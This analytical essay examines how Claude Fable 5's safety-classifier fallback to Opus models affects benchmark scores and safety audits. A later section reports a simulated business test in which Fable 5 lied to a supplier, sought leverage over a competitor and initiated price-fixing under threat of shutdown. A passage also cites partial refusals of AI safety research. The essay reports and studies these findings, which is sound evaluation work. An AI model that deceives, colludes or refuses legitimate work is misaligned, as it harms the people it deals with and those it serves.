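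InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted Mike Hearn, who saw no sign of unit tests and thought Anthropic was simply relying more on evaluations. Unit tests check a piece of code against a known correct result. Hearn's example was the token-selection fault, but his criticism applies at least as well to the routing fault, because testing whether a short request can reach a long-context server doesn't require judging the quality of any answer.

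In March and April 2026, users again reported worse answers, this time because of three changes to Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. The API was unaffected, so API tests of the models could not have found these faults.

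At first the complaints again looked like normal variation, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. An unrelated change to the display hid the idle-session bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public builds. The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing before release. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and the instruction lowered scores on one of them by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

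Anthropic then promised that more of its staff would use the public build and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also planned to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable. If Anthropic randomly chooses who gets such a change first, it can compare those users with the rest over the same days. It had no such comparison group when complaints spiked on 29 August 2025.

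## Claude Fable 5 on capability benchmarks: several scores for one model name

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In June 2026, the testing company Vals AI published two scores for Claude Fable 5 on this benchmark, 93% and 56%, and both are correct. They differ because Fable 5's safety classifiers blocked a large share of the questions, a second model answered them, and Vals AI counted those answers differently in each score.

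Fable 5 is an unusually good case for studying this problem because the same model also exists without the switching. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, without Fable's extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A Mythos 5 score is therefore a close estimate of Fable 5's model-alone value, the score it would get if it answered every turn itself. Most outside evaluators had no access to Mythos 5 and had to work from Fable 5 results that mixed answers from more than one model.

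### From a blocked request to a recorded answer

Fable's extra classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's outputs. For AI development, Anthropic at first altered the model's own capabilities instead of switching models, but dropped that approach within days.

Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to Fable after a fallback in its apps may soon be on Opus again, because the classifiers check the whole conversation, including the request that triggered the fallback. At launch, the fallback was always Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic now sends biology, chemistry and AI-development requests to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback.

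Without a configured fallback, the API reports a blocked request as successful, with "refusal" as the stop reason. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that developers have to ask for a fallback on every request, and that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can leave it out. When several agents work in one session, only the agent that received the refusal moves to Opus. If a classifier fires partway through a streamed answer, the API keeps the text so far and Opus continues from it, so a single answer can contain text from two models.

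Products record the switch differently. The apps label the answer, some other interfaces log a session event, and the API marks the point in the response where the model changed. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API can send later turns straight to Opus, and those turns have no marker because no switch happened during them. An evaluator who counts markers will therefore undercount the turns that Opus answered. Bricken and colleagues recommend using the usage record instead, which lists every model that worked on a turn.

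Inspect, the evaluation tool of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), stores both the requested model and the answering model for each response. Turning fallback on gives an evaluator more answers, but according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the API does not report which category triggered the block once a fallback has answered. With fallback off, a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a failure to solve the task.

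*RareBench*, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, shows how misleading it can be to score refusals as zero. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases and scored 0.36%, while three other models refused none and scored between 21% and 28%. The paper rightly says that this score does not measure diagnostic ability. Four correct diagnoses out of 1,122 would give 0.36%, so Fable 5 was probably right in four of its six usable answers. The paper also reports a check for whether Opus 4.8 had answered instead. All 1,945 refused items across its benchmarks carried the name claude-fable-5, as expected from an API without a configured fallback.

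### How evaluators scored blocked tasks

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, credits Fable 5 with every answer returned, including those by Opus, so the score blends both models' performance. In its launch results, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of 10 benchmarks, with a score of 64.9.

Vals AI also ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, but it published a strict score beside the blended one, counting every task that needed the fallback as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the strict rule lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, which covers many kinds of work, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the rank from second to 94th.

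Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, reports a composite score for Fable 5 and a score for the untouched subset, the tasks on which Fable 5 gave every answer itself. It compares Fable 5 with other models on both scores. Blocked tasks don't count against Fable 5, as they do in strict scores. But the comparison is only partly fair, because the untouched subset includes only runs that passed Fable 5's classifiers, while the other models' runs were not filtered this way.

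Anthropic's system card reports some benchmark results for Mythos 5, some for Fable 5 with its production safeguards, and some for both. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, Anthropic reports a range of 84–93% for Mythos 5 and no result for Fable 5, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the core task. A blended score for Fable 5 would have mostly reflected Opus 4.8's performance. The omission is reasonable, but someone who wants to use Fable 5 for such work needs to know that they would get roughly Opus 4.8's results, which range from 79% to 88%.

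Scoring the product makes sense because a company choosing a coding agent has little use for the score of a model it cannot buy. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in locked-down environments, requests the fallback on every call so that its results match what an organisation would deploy. However, a blended score describes the product only for users whose mix of tasks is similar to the benchmark's, and it can change whenever Anthropic retunes a classifier.

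The case for scoring the model is that researchers comparing models do not want to measure model developers' safety policies at the same time. A strict score still reflects those policies, although it may look like the purer measure. It is closer to a product score for a developer who uses the API without a fallback. Safety auditors face the same choice between the model and the product, as the next section describes.

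*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate environments in text, shows how far a strict score, which counts refusals as failures, can mislead about progress. Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and the newer Fable 5.1 refused 41%, nearly all because of a cybersecurity classifier. The two models scored almost the same on the items they answered, 36.8% and 36.6%. Their strict scores were about 7% and 22%, and the classifier firing less often could account for the whole increase.

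The near-tie doesn't prove that the two models are equally able, because Fable 5.1 answered about three times as many items. The models also answered a different mix of items, since Fable 5 refused 84.5% of one of the benchmark's two groups and 68.1% of the other, while Fable 5.1 refused 40.9% in both. A fair comparison would use only the items that both models answered.

### The missing points on Terminal-Bench

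Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent completes in a command-line environment. Anthropic ran each task five times, for 445 trials, and reported these mean scores:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, or 93 of them, a classifier fired and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial. If Fable 5 scored like Mythos 5 on the other trials and like Opus 4.8 on these, we would expect

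0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

The actual score is 2.6 points lower, which is about 12 trials.

An obvious explanation is that the flagged tasks were harder than average, but extra difficulty alone would not lower the score below 86.9%. On the unflagged trials, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the difference between their overall scores comes entirely from the flagged ones. Let f be the share of trials with a fallback and g the gap on those trials between Mythos 5 and the combination of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Then, apart from chance,

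Mythos 5's score − Fable 5's score = f × g

With a difference of 3.7 points and f = 0.209, g is about 18 points. The simple mixture uses a g of 5.3 points, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 over all tasks. If the flagged tasks were harder for both models by the same amount, g would still be 5.3 points and the prediction 86.9%, so the gap between the systems must be wider on the flagged trials.

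Two things could plausibly explain a wider gap. First, the classifiers target cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 is especially strong. Anthropic reports that it scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Second, the handoff itself may have hurt Opus 4.8, which had to continue from another model's plan and half-finished files and might have done better from a clean start. A later section covers experiments that measure handoff effects directly.

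Opus 4.8's results on the flagged tasks would help distinguish between these explanations. If Opus 4.8 alone were about 18 points behind Mythos 5 on them, a difference in ability would be enough to explain the shortfall. If it were only 5 points behind, the handoff would be the more likely cause. Anthropic has these results, since it ran Opus 4.8 on all 89 tasks.

The 2.6-point shortfall could also be due to chance. Its standard error is about 2.1 points if we treat the trials as independent. The true standard error is probably smaller because all three systems attempted the same 89 tasks, and some tasks are easy or hard for every system. The estimate of g is even less certain, with a standard error of up to 11 points. The result is weak evidence that fallback lowers the score more than the simple mixture implies.

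Differences between test set-ups can affect a score as much as the fallback does. For Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a blended score of 85.0% and a strict score of 79.0%, while Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a blended score of 91.4%. The two blended scores differ by 6.4 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points between Vals AI's blended and strict scores. The scaffold around the model may be one cause. Anthropic found that one common scaffold for this benchmark ran out of time 2.7 times as often as another.

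### What a pair of scores implies

Publishing a blended and a strict score together is much more useful than publishing either alone, because the difference between them is the share of all tasks that succeeded with the fallback's help. On GPQA Diamond, that share was 93.18% − 55.56% = 37.62%.

From that figure, we can work out limits on Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself, even without knowing how many it answered:

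1. The fallback must have answered at least 37.62% of the questions, since it got that many right. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.38%.
2. Fable 5 got 55.56% of all the questions right, so its accuracy on its own questions was at least 55.56 / 62.38, or 89.1%.
3. Fable 5 must have answered at least the 55.56% it got right. If it answered no others, its accuracy on its own questions was 100%.

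Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself was therefore between 89.1% and 100%. Its 94th place under the strict score reflects how often the classifiers fired and is almost no evidence of how much science it knows.

Fable 5 never answered the blocked questions, so these limits do not apply to them. It might have got all of them wrong or all of them right, so on this evidence its model-alone value on the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 55.56% to 100%. Anthropic's reported score of 94.1% for Mythos 5 narrows that range considerably, and is less than a point above Vals AI's blended score for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 answered about 40% of the questions, but it does so well on this benchmark that the switch barely affects the blended score. A blended score close to the model-alone value therefore does not show that the fallback was rarely used.

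When the evaluator also reports the share of tasks with a fallback, the calculation gives exact figures instead of limits. If b is the blended score, s the strict score and r the share of tasks with a fallback, then

success on untouched tasks = s / (1 − r)

success on fallback-assisted tasks = (b − s) / r

and the model-alone value lies between s and s + r. Vals AI reported all three numbers for Fable 5.1 on two benchmarks, shown here beside GPQA Diamond.

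| | GPQA Diamond (Fable 5) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Fable 5.1) | SRE Bench (Fable 5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a fallback | 38–44% | 8.6% (23 of 267) | 74.4% (195 of 262) |
| Blended score | 93.2% | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Strict score | 55.6% | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Success on untouched tasks | 89–100% | 86% | 42% |
| Success on assisted tasks | 85–100% | 70% | 16% |
| Possible model-alone value | 56–100% | 79–88% | 11–85% |

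The range for the model-alone value is exactly as wide as the fallback share. It is narrow enough to be useful for Terminal-Bench, but so wide for SRE Bench that readers can learn almost nothing from the scores about how Fable 5.1 would do without the classifiers.

On SRE Bench, the system solved 28 of the 67 untouched tasks (42%) and 32 of the 195 assisted ones (16%). The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap of about 26 points can't be read as Fable 5.1's advantage over its fallback. A task joined the assisted group when it triggered a classifier, and harder tasks may well have done so more often. Run length alone could produce this pattern. If each step of a run has a 2% chance of triggering a classifier, a run of 10 steps has an 18% chance of a fallback and a run of 50 steps has a 64% chance. Hard tasks tend to take more steps, so they would end up mostly in the assisted group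 even if difficulty had no effect on the chance of a trigger at each step.

The 16% also isn't the fallback's own success rate, because Opus may have done nearly all of an assisted task or only the last step, and Fable 5.1 may have already made the mistake that caused the failure. Running the Opus models alone on all 262 tasks would allow a fair comparison on the 67 tasks where the fallback wasn't used, but it wouldn't show how Fable 5.1 would have done on the other 195.

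The fallback model can also score higher than Fable 5. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5 at 63 on its index and Fable 5 at 62. Anthropic has sent Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 5 since August at the latest, so a fallback on those requests doesn't necessarily lower the blended score and might raise it.

### Sessions, tasks and tokens

Reported refusal and fallback rates for Fable models range from 2% to 100%, and much of this variation comes from what the evaluators counted and which tasks they used. Anthropic has said that fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis recorded it in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, and in 9% of those on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a rate of only 2% on GDPval-AA, the company's benchmark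 of office work.

The 5% and 8% figures do not conflict. The 5% covers ordinary use, in which most people rarely ask about virology or malware, while the 8% covers benchmarks that contain a lot of science. The figures also use different units, sessions and tasks, which can contain different numbers of requests.

For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis used a different measure and reported that the fallback wrote about 4% of the output tokens. The change from 8% to 4% therefore does not show that the fallback rate halved. In a hypothetical benchmark, 90 short questions take 2,000 tokens each and 10 agent tasks take 50,000 each. If 8 short questions fall back, the fallback rate is 8% of tasks but 2.4% of tokens. If instead 2 agent tasks fall back halfway through, the rate is 2% of tasks but 7.4% of tokens. Artificial Analysis also changed several benchmarks in its index between June and September,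 so even results on the same measure would not have been strictly comparable.

For agents, the fallback rate depends on whether it includes tasks that the fallback model handled only in part. In *Permission Denied*, Fable 5 completed 72.4% of the trials alone, Opus 4.8 served every request in 12.9%, and both models worked on the remaining 14.7%. The fallback rate is therefore 27.6% if it includes every trial that Opus 4.8 worked on, and 12.9% if it includes only the trials that Opus 4.8 handled alone.

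The denominator behind Fable 5's scores on Agents' Last Exam is unclear. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) publicly released only 150 of the 1,490 task instances in *Agents' Last Exam*, to keep the rest out of training data. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* defines the pass rate as the share of tasks that an agent completes in full. According to The Batch, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, passed 22.8% of the untouched ones and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8, and had a composite pass rate of 22.0%.

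These numbers do not fit together as a simple mixture. With 35% of tasks diverted, the composite should be

0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%

A composite of 22.0% requires a diverted share of about 15%, which is too far from 35% for rounding to explain. The 35% and the pass rates may refer to different sets of tasks. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, a secondary source, describes two leaderboards, one with tasks that require licensed software and one without them. The 35% might also count every task with a refusal, including some that the evaluators did not place in the diverted group. The mismatch remains unresolved, so we should not use the 35% to calculate anything else.

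The uncertainty has little effect on the comparison on the untouched tasks. Fable 5 scored 22.8% on them, close to the 23.8% of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model at the time. On the composite, which includes the diverted tasks, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so GPT-5.5's lead was 2.0 percentage points instead of 1.0.

### Changed classifiers as a before-and-after experiment

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after launch and re-released it in July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. Mercor, which tests AI on professional work, had run its benchmarks before the withdrawal and ran them again after the re-release. This gave outsiders a rare chance to see how sending more requests to another model affects a product's scores.

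Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, fell from 65.5% to 54.8%, with nearly all of the drop in one of the benchmark's two categories. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives the breakdown, and Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents* gives the fallback model's scores.

| APEX-SWE category | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, July | Opus 4.8 alone |
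|---|---|---|---|
| Observability (diagnosing and debugging systems) | 69.7% | 50.3% | 43.3% |
| Integration (building and connecting systems) | 61.3% | 59.3% | 47.3% |

The fall in observability is too large to be chance. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives a margin of ±6.2 points for the overall June score. If this is a 95% interval and each category has half the tasks, the margin for a change in one category is about 12 points, well below the 19-point fall in observability. The 2-point fall in integration could be chance.

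The size of the fall tells us roughly how many tasks must have switched. If the flagged tasks were typical and the handoff cost nothing, observability would drop to 50.3% once about 73% of the tasks that Fable 5 had handled in June went to Opus 4.8:

(69.7 − 50.3) / (69.7 − 43.3) = 0.73

The same calculation for integration gives 14%. A smaller share would be enough to explain the drop if the handoff itself hurt performance, or if the new classifier caught the tasks on which Fable 5 had its biggest lead. Counting the tasks that fell back would show how much of the drop the simple mixture explains.

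A second benchmark offers some support for such a high share, though the evidence is second-hand. The personal blog Rentier Digital reports that 9 of 12 TypeScript debugging tasks on BridgeBench, a coding benchmark, went to Opus 4.8 after the re-release. Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, a far steeper drop than Mercor's, because BridgeBench scored every rerouted task as zero. If Fable 5 kept its average of 86.2 on a quarter of the tasks and got zero on the rest, the score would be 21.6, so the scoring rule could account for the entire fall even if Fable 5's own answers were no worse.

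The change in July might have come from something other than the classifier, such as a server fault or a change to the model. Results on APEX-Agents, Mercor's other benchmark, make a general decline less likely. Its tasks cover law, banking and consulting, which should rarely trigger a cybersecurity classifier, and Fable 5's score fell only from 43.6% to 43.3%. The Integration score barely changed either. A difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change on APEX-Agents from the change on APEX-SWE, gives a fall of 10.4 points. We can attribute this fall to the classifier as long as nothing else changed that would have affected debugging but not legal or financial work.

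The July comparison gives the original release of Fable 5 a baseline score of 43.6% on APEX-Agents, with about 1.37 million tokens and 14.3 steps per run. In June, Mercor had published a score of 45.0%, with an average of 924,000 tokens and 22.6 steps. Mercor must have changed either the set-up or its way of counting. The July comparison may still be sound if it treats both releases alike, but the June score is not directly comparable with the July one.

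The comparison shows that people who used Fable 5 for debugging probably got worse results in July than in June, but not that the model itself became worse at debugging. Mercor suggests that the re-release "seems to struggle with diagnosis, as opposed to construction", which is true of the served system. Fable 5 may have been just as good at diagnosis as before but had fewer opportunities to do it. The scores also cannot separate the effect of Opus 4.8's weaker debugging from the effect of its taking over partway through a task.

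In August, Anthropic made a change in the opposite direction, retraining the biology classifier to let through more health and education questions. Anthropic reported that, in its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The effect on the overall fallback rate depends on what share of fallbacks were biology-related. If biology caused half of all fallbacks and 5% of sessions had a fallback, the overall rate would fall to about 2.9%.

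The 85% also does not apply to users whose questions differ from the ones Anthropic tested. The bioinformatics company LatchBio tested Fable 5.1, released after the August update, on its own benchmarks of biological research. The model refused every long-horizon task and nearly all the tasks on therapeutics and biosecurity. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure, since the update was meant for everyday questions and still blocks professional research in areas such as virology and drug design.

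Measuring the update's effect on answer quality would require running the old and new classifiers on the same questions, with the same version of Fable and the same fallback. The published scores from June and September do not isolate this effect because, between those months, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, retrained the biology classifier and changed the biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A higher blended score on biology questions in September could come from any of these changes.

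## Claude Fable 5 in safety tests: the model alone and the system users reach

Like companies that run benchmarks, safety testers have to choose between testing the model and testing the product. The published results for Fable 5 make it easy to confuse the two. Readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the product's classifiers. They may also judge the product by the model's answers to requests that seldom reach the model when users send them.

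### Two test objects in one system card

Anthropic covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a single system card in June 2026 and decided for each evaluation which of them to test. Tests of Mythos 5 measure what the underlying model does, while those of Fable 5 measure what the public gets. Anthropic mostly tested Mythos 5 in the alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse.

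Anthropic wanted to assess the model itself, across many scaffolds and system prompts, rather than the effects of particular apps and external safeguards. This is sensible because results for the bare model still hold when the classifiers change, and they apply directly to the vetted partners who use Mythos 5. But Anthropic acknowledges that these results do not capture the effects of Fable's extra safeguards or its switching between models.

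The largest part of the assessment was an automated audit. One AI model, the investigator, plays the user and sets up scenarios for the model under test, and a second model, the judge, scores the transcripts. Each tested model went through about 2,900 investigations. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to misuse as Opus 4.8. The absolute scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, so they are useful mainly for comparing models.

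In its launch post, Anthropic inferred that Fable 5's level of alignment "will be similar" to that of Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. This holds for the requests that Fable 5 answers. When a classifier fires, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the inference holds only to the extent that Opus 4.8 is equally well aligned, as it roughly was in June.

The inference is riskier for refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5 partially refused 7.2% of requests to help with AI safety research, the lowest rate of the four Claude models it tested. A safety researcher who uses Fable 5 could run into more obstacles than this rate suggests, because Fable also has a classifier for frontier AI development.

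### The audit with the safeguards on

To partly fill this gap, Anthropic ran a smaller audit of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, each with the misuse classifiers used in early June. Fable 5 kept its fallback to Opus 4.8. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.8, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, acted as the investigator and could take up to 50 actions per investigation. It ran about 440 investigations of each product, all based on scenarios meant to elicit misuse. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse overall than the other two, and over half of its transcripts included a fallback to Opus 4.8.

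The score measures how the served system responds to people trying to misuse Fable 5. It depends on Fable 5's refusals, how well the classifiers choose which turns to divert, and Opus 4.8's refusals.

The product did better than Opus 4.8, even though it consists of Opus 4.8 and a model that is about equally susceptible to misuse. If the classifiers had diverted turns at random, we would expect the product to score about the same as either model. They may have caught the turns on which Fable 5 would have helped and Opus 4.8 would not. Alternatively, the blocks may have slowed the investigator down. A blocked investigator has to spend some of its 50 actions on a new approach, so the limit may have favoured the product with the most sensitive classifiers. If so, Fable 5's advantage would be smaller against an attacker who could take more actions.

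Running Mythos 5 without the extra classifiers, on the same scenarios and with the same limit, would have shown how much the safeguards contributed. The main audit is a poor substitute because it covered a much wider range of scenarios and also used a second investigator.

Reading such a score as the model's can understate how often the model helps with misuse, as an invented example shows. Suppose the bare model would help with 10 of 100 misuse attempts. The classifiers divert 60 attempts, including 8 of those 10, to the fallback, which helps with 2 of the 60. The product then helps with 4% of attempts, but an attacker who got past the classifiers would succeed 10% of the time. Counting only the 40 attempts the model answered gives 2 of 40, or 5%, which is still too low because the classifiers diverted 8 of the 10 attempts it would have helped with.

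Anthropic reports the share of turns, branches and investigations in which the classifiers blocked each product. The investigator can rewind a conversation or start again, so one investigation can contain dozens of conversations, or branches. If each investigation had five branches of six turns, and every turn had an independent 5% chance of a block, 26% of branches and 79% of investigations would contain at least one block. Real blocks probably cluster in the most harmful conversations, which would bring the three rates closer together.

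The rate per investigation is most relevant for a persistent attacker, and the rate per branch for someone who tries once. None of the three rates measures the share of answers that Opus 4.8 wrote, because Opus can answer several more turns after a single block. All three also come from deliberate attempts at misuse, so "over half" is compatible with a fallback in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions.

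### A test in which the fallback never answered

In an outside test by Andon Labs, Fable 5 ran a simulated vending-machine business in competition with other models. The system prompt warned that all but the most profitable agents would be shut down after a year. According to a footnote by Anthropic, nothing in the evaluation triggered a fallback, so it tested the underlying model alone. The model-alone, served-system and as-answered values are therefore the same for these tasks.

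Andon Labs reported that Fable 5 was in some respects less aligned than Opus 4.8. It lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could control the competitor's prices. It was also the only model to initiate price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In its reasoning, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before going ahead. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but even after adjusting for this, its rate of collusion was more than double that of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sometimes justified its conduct by saying that nobody real would be harmed, so it might behave better in a real business.

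The extra classifiers did nothing to prevent this, as we would expect, since they filter for topics such as malware and biology. The audit with safeguards on measured whether Fable 5 helps people who ask for something harmful, so a good result there is little evidence about how it treats suppliers and competitors when it runs a business. But without the footnote, readers could not have ruled out that Opus 4.8 produced some of the behaviour.

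### Health questions diverted from Fable 5

A classifier can also divert harmless requests. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened to medical questions of the sort people type into a search engine. They took the first 500 questions, in alphabetical order, from a public set of 3,173 and entered each once into the Claude app, in a new session with default settings. They did this from 9 to 12 June 2026, the only days the original release was available.

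Two reviewers independently coded whether a notice of the fallback appeared before any answer text. They agreed on 474 of the 500 responses, and a third reviewer settled the rest. Fable 5 handed over 243 questions (48.6%) before writing anything. It began to answer the other 257, but a safety interruption cut off 21 of those answers, so it completed 236 (47.2% of all questions).

The rates varied widely by topic and type of question:

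| Questions | Sent to the fallback | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 32 of 36 | 89% |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 | 79% |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 | 68% |
| Muscles and bones | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Prognosis or severity, all topics | 101 of 160 | 63% |
| Definition, all topics | 137 of 276 | 50% |
| Diagnosis or treatment, all topics | 1 of 55 | 2% |

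The difference between question types may come mostly from vocabulary. Questions about treatment rarely name a disease, while 27 of the 30 questions containing the word "cancer" went to the fallback. "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" was one of them, but Fable 5 itself answered "Does a lump mean cancer?" Only an experiment that rewords the same question could separate the effect of wording from that of topic. Several topics have fewer than 20 questions, so their exact order is uncertain.

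Most of the 243 questions that Fable 5 handed over seem to pose little danger. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model used for comparison, answered 90% of them, and they accounted for only 25 of the 95 questions it declined overall. But the study does not prove that all 243 were harmless, because nobody assessed this independently and 73 of the full set of 500 questions touched on sensitive matters such as emergencies and mental health.

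An audit that counts only harmful answers would not detect any of this. If every answer to the 500 questions is safe, the product gets a perfect score whether the fallback rate is 0%, 49% or 100%. Adiniaev and colleagues point out that an update could double the fallback rate on ordinary health questions without attracting attention, whereas a similar rise in false answers would be noticed. They consider the interrupted answers more worrying for patients, because a medical answer that is cut off may stop before a warning.

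The handovers are harder to assess because the researchers did not record Opus 4.8's answers, which may have been as good as Fable 5's would have been. People often did not get the model they had selected, but the study does not show that they got worse advice.

The handovers matter to evaluators in any case. If a study of Fable 5's cancer advice had put the same questions to the app, Fable 5 would have written at most 4 of the 36 answers. In the main audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 refused harmless requests less than any other recent Claude model. That accurately describes the bare model, but it would have misled a hospital about how often Fable 5 itself would answer patients' questions.

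The underlying model matters more on mental health, where Fable 5 began to answer 14 of the 19 questions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely addressed this by changing the system prompt in its app. Developers who use the API without that prompt do not get the correction, even when no classifier fires and the same model answers.

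The 48.6% applies only to Fable 5's first four days, and the rate has probably fallen a good deal since the August update to the biology classifier.

### Choosing the comparison model in advance

A safety score for a system that switches between models means little without a baseline, usually the best single model. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, show that the outcome of this comparison can depend on whether the evaluator picks that model before or after seeing the test results. They studied routers that try to send each request to the model least likely to give a harmful answer. Their main data were 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories.

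The study held back whole categories of requests for testing, since a safety router has to handle requests unlike those it was tuned on. It then compared the router with two single models: the one with the fewest harmful answers on the remaining categories, which an operator could have chosen in advance, and the one that proved safest on the test requests. The table gives average rates of harmful answers by number of available models.

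| Models available | Best model in hindsight | Router | Model chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

The router is slightly better on average than the model chosen in advance, but it always looks harmful when compared with the best model in hindsight. In each set of test requests, at least one of the 44 available models gave no harmful answers, so even a perfect router could only have tied with the best model in hindsight. No operator could have chosen that model, because the choice requires knowing the results.

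The hindsight comparison always favours the single model, since the evaluator picks whichever one did best, but the size of this error varies between tests and is uncertain for any new evaluation. In the table, the single model's advantage ranges from about 4 to 11 percentage points. When the test requests came from the same categories as the rest, it was only 0.3 to 3.0 points, and the router beat even the best model in hindsight. Bhatti and Vaddina also checked seven sets of safety data, and only three passed the statistical test they had specified beforehand. With 44 models, the advantage shrinks from 11.3 points to 1.2 if one AI judge, instead of two, decides what counts as harmful.

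The router's small advantage is also weak evidence for routing. With two models available, about 98% of its average gain came from choosing a better fixed model, and it hardly ever used both models for the test requests. The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, a drawback that a harm score would not measure.

Bhatti and Vaddina propose that evaluators:

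1. state which groups of requests they hold back for testing;
2. choose the comparison model on the other data and then keep it fixed;
3. report the best model in hindsight separately, as a reference point;
4. publish the paired results for every request, along with the groups, so that readers can redo the comparison either way.

By this standard, Opus 4.8 was a fair comparison for Fable 5 in the June audit. It was both the previous public model and the fallback, so the choice did not depend on the results. A reader could still introduce the error by comparing Fable 5 with whichever model scored best on each type of misuse. Fable 5's extra classifiers target only a few fields, whereas the audit's measures of misuse include fraud and election tampering, so a low average does not imply equal protection against every type.

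### The practice in later system cards

In later system cards, the alignment assessment still focused mainly on the bare model, but Anthropic tested the full system more broadly. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, it ran its standard behavioural audit with the classifiers and fallback switched on, in about 1,000 investigations per model. This audit was no longer limited to misuse, and it compared the full system with Opus 5 alone.

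The full system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures, including cooperation with clearly offensive hacking, because Opus 5 was better aligned than Opus 4.8, the model that took over after a block. In June, the two models behind Fable 5 had been about equally well aligned, and the comparison was with other products.

Anthropic nevertheless considers the full system safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and its help is less useful to an attacker. At such low scores, the audit measures a model's willingness to help more than the damage that help could do. As a hypothetical example, if the stronger model helped with 2% of harmful requests and the fallback with 3%, but the stronger model's help were three times as useful, the expected harm per 100 requests would be 6 units for the stronger model and 3 for the fallback, despite the fallback's worse score. The argument is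 plausible, but confirming it would require measuring how useful the help is on the diverted requests.

In September, Anthropic ran a similar comparison for Fable 5.1, with about 720 investigations per model, and again found that the fallback made several scores slightly worse. Fable 5.1 had all its classifiers and fell back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, depending on the topic. Mythos 5.1 had every classifier except the cybersecurity ones, and when a classifier blocked it, it stopped instead of falling back to another model.

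The two arms therefore differed in both the classifiers and the fallback. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5.1's slightly higher score for offensive hacking to the classifiers it lacked, and Fable 5.1's worse scores elsewhere to the fallback. A third arm, with all the classifiers but no fallback, would have separated the two effects. The card's introduction to its evaluations describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but in this audit it ran behind most of the classifiers.

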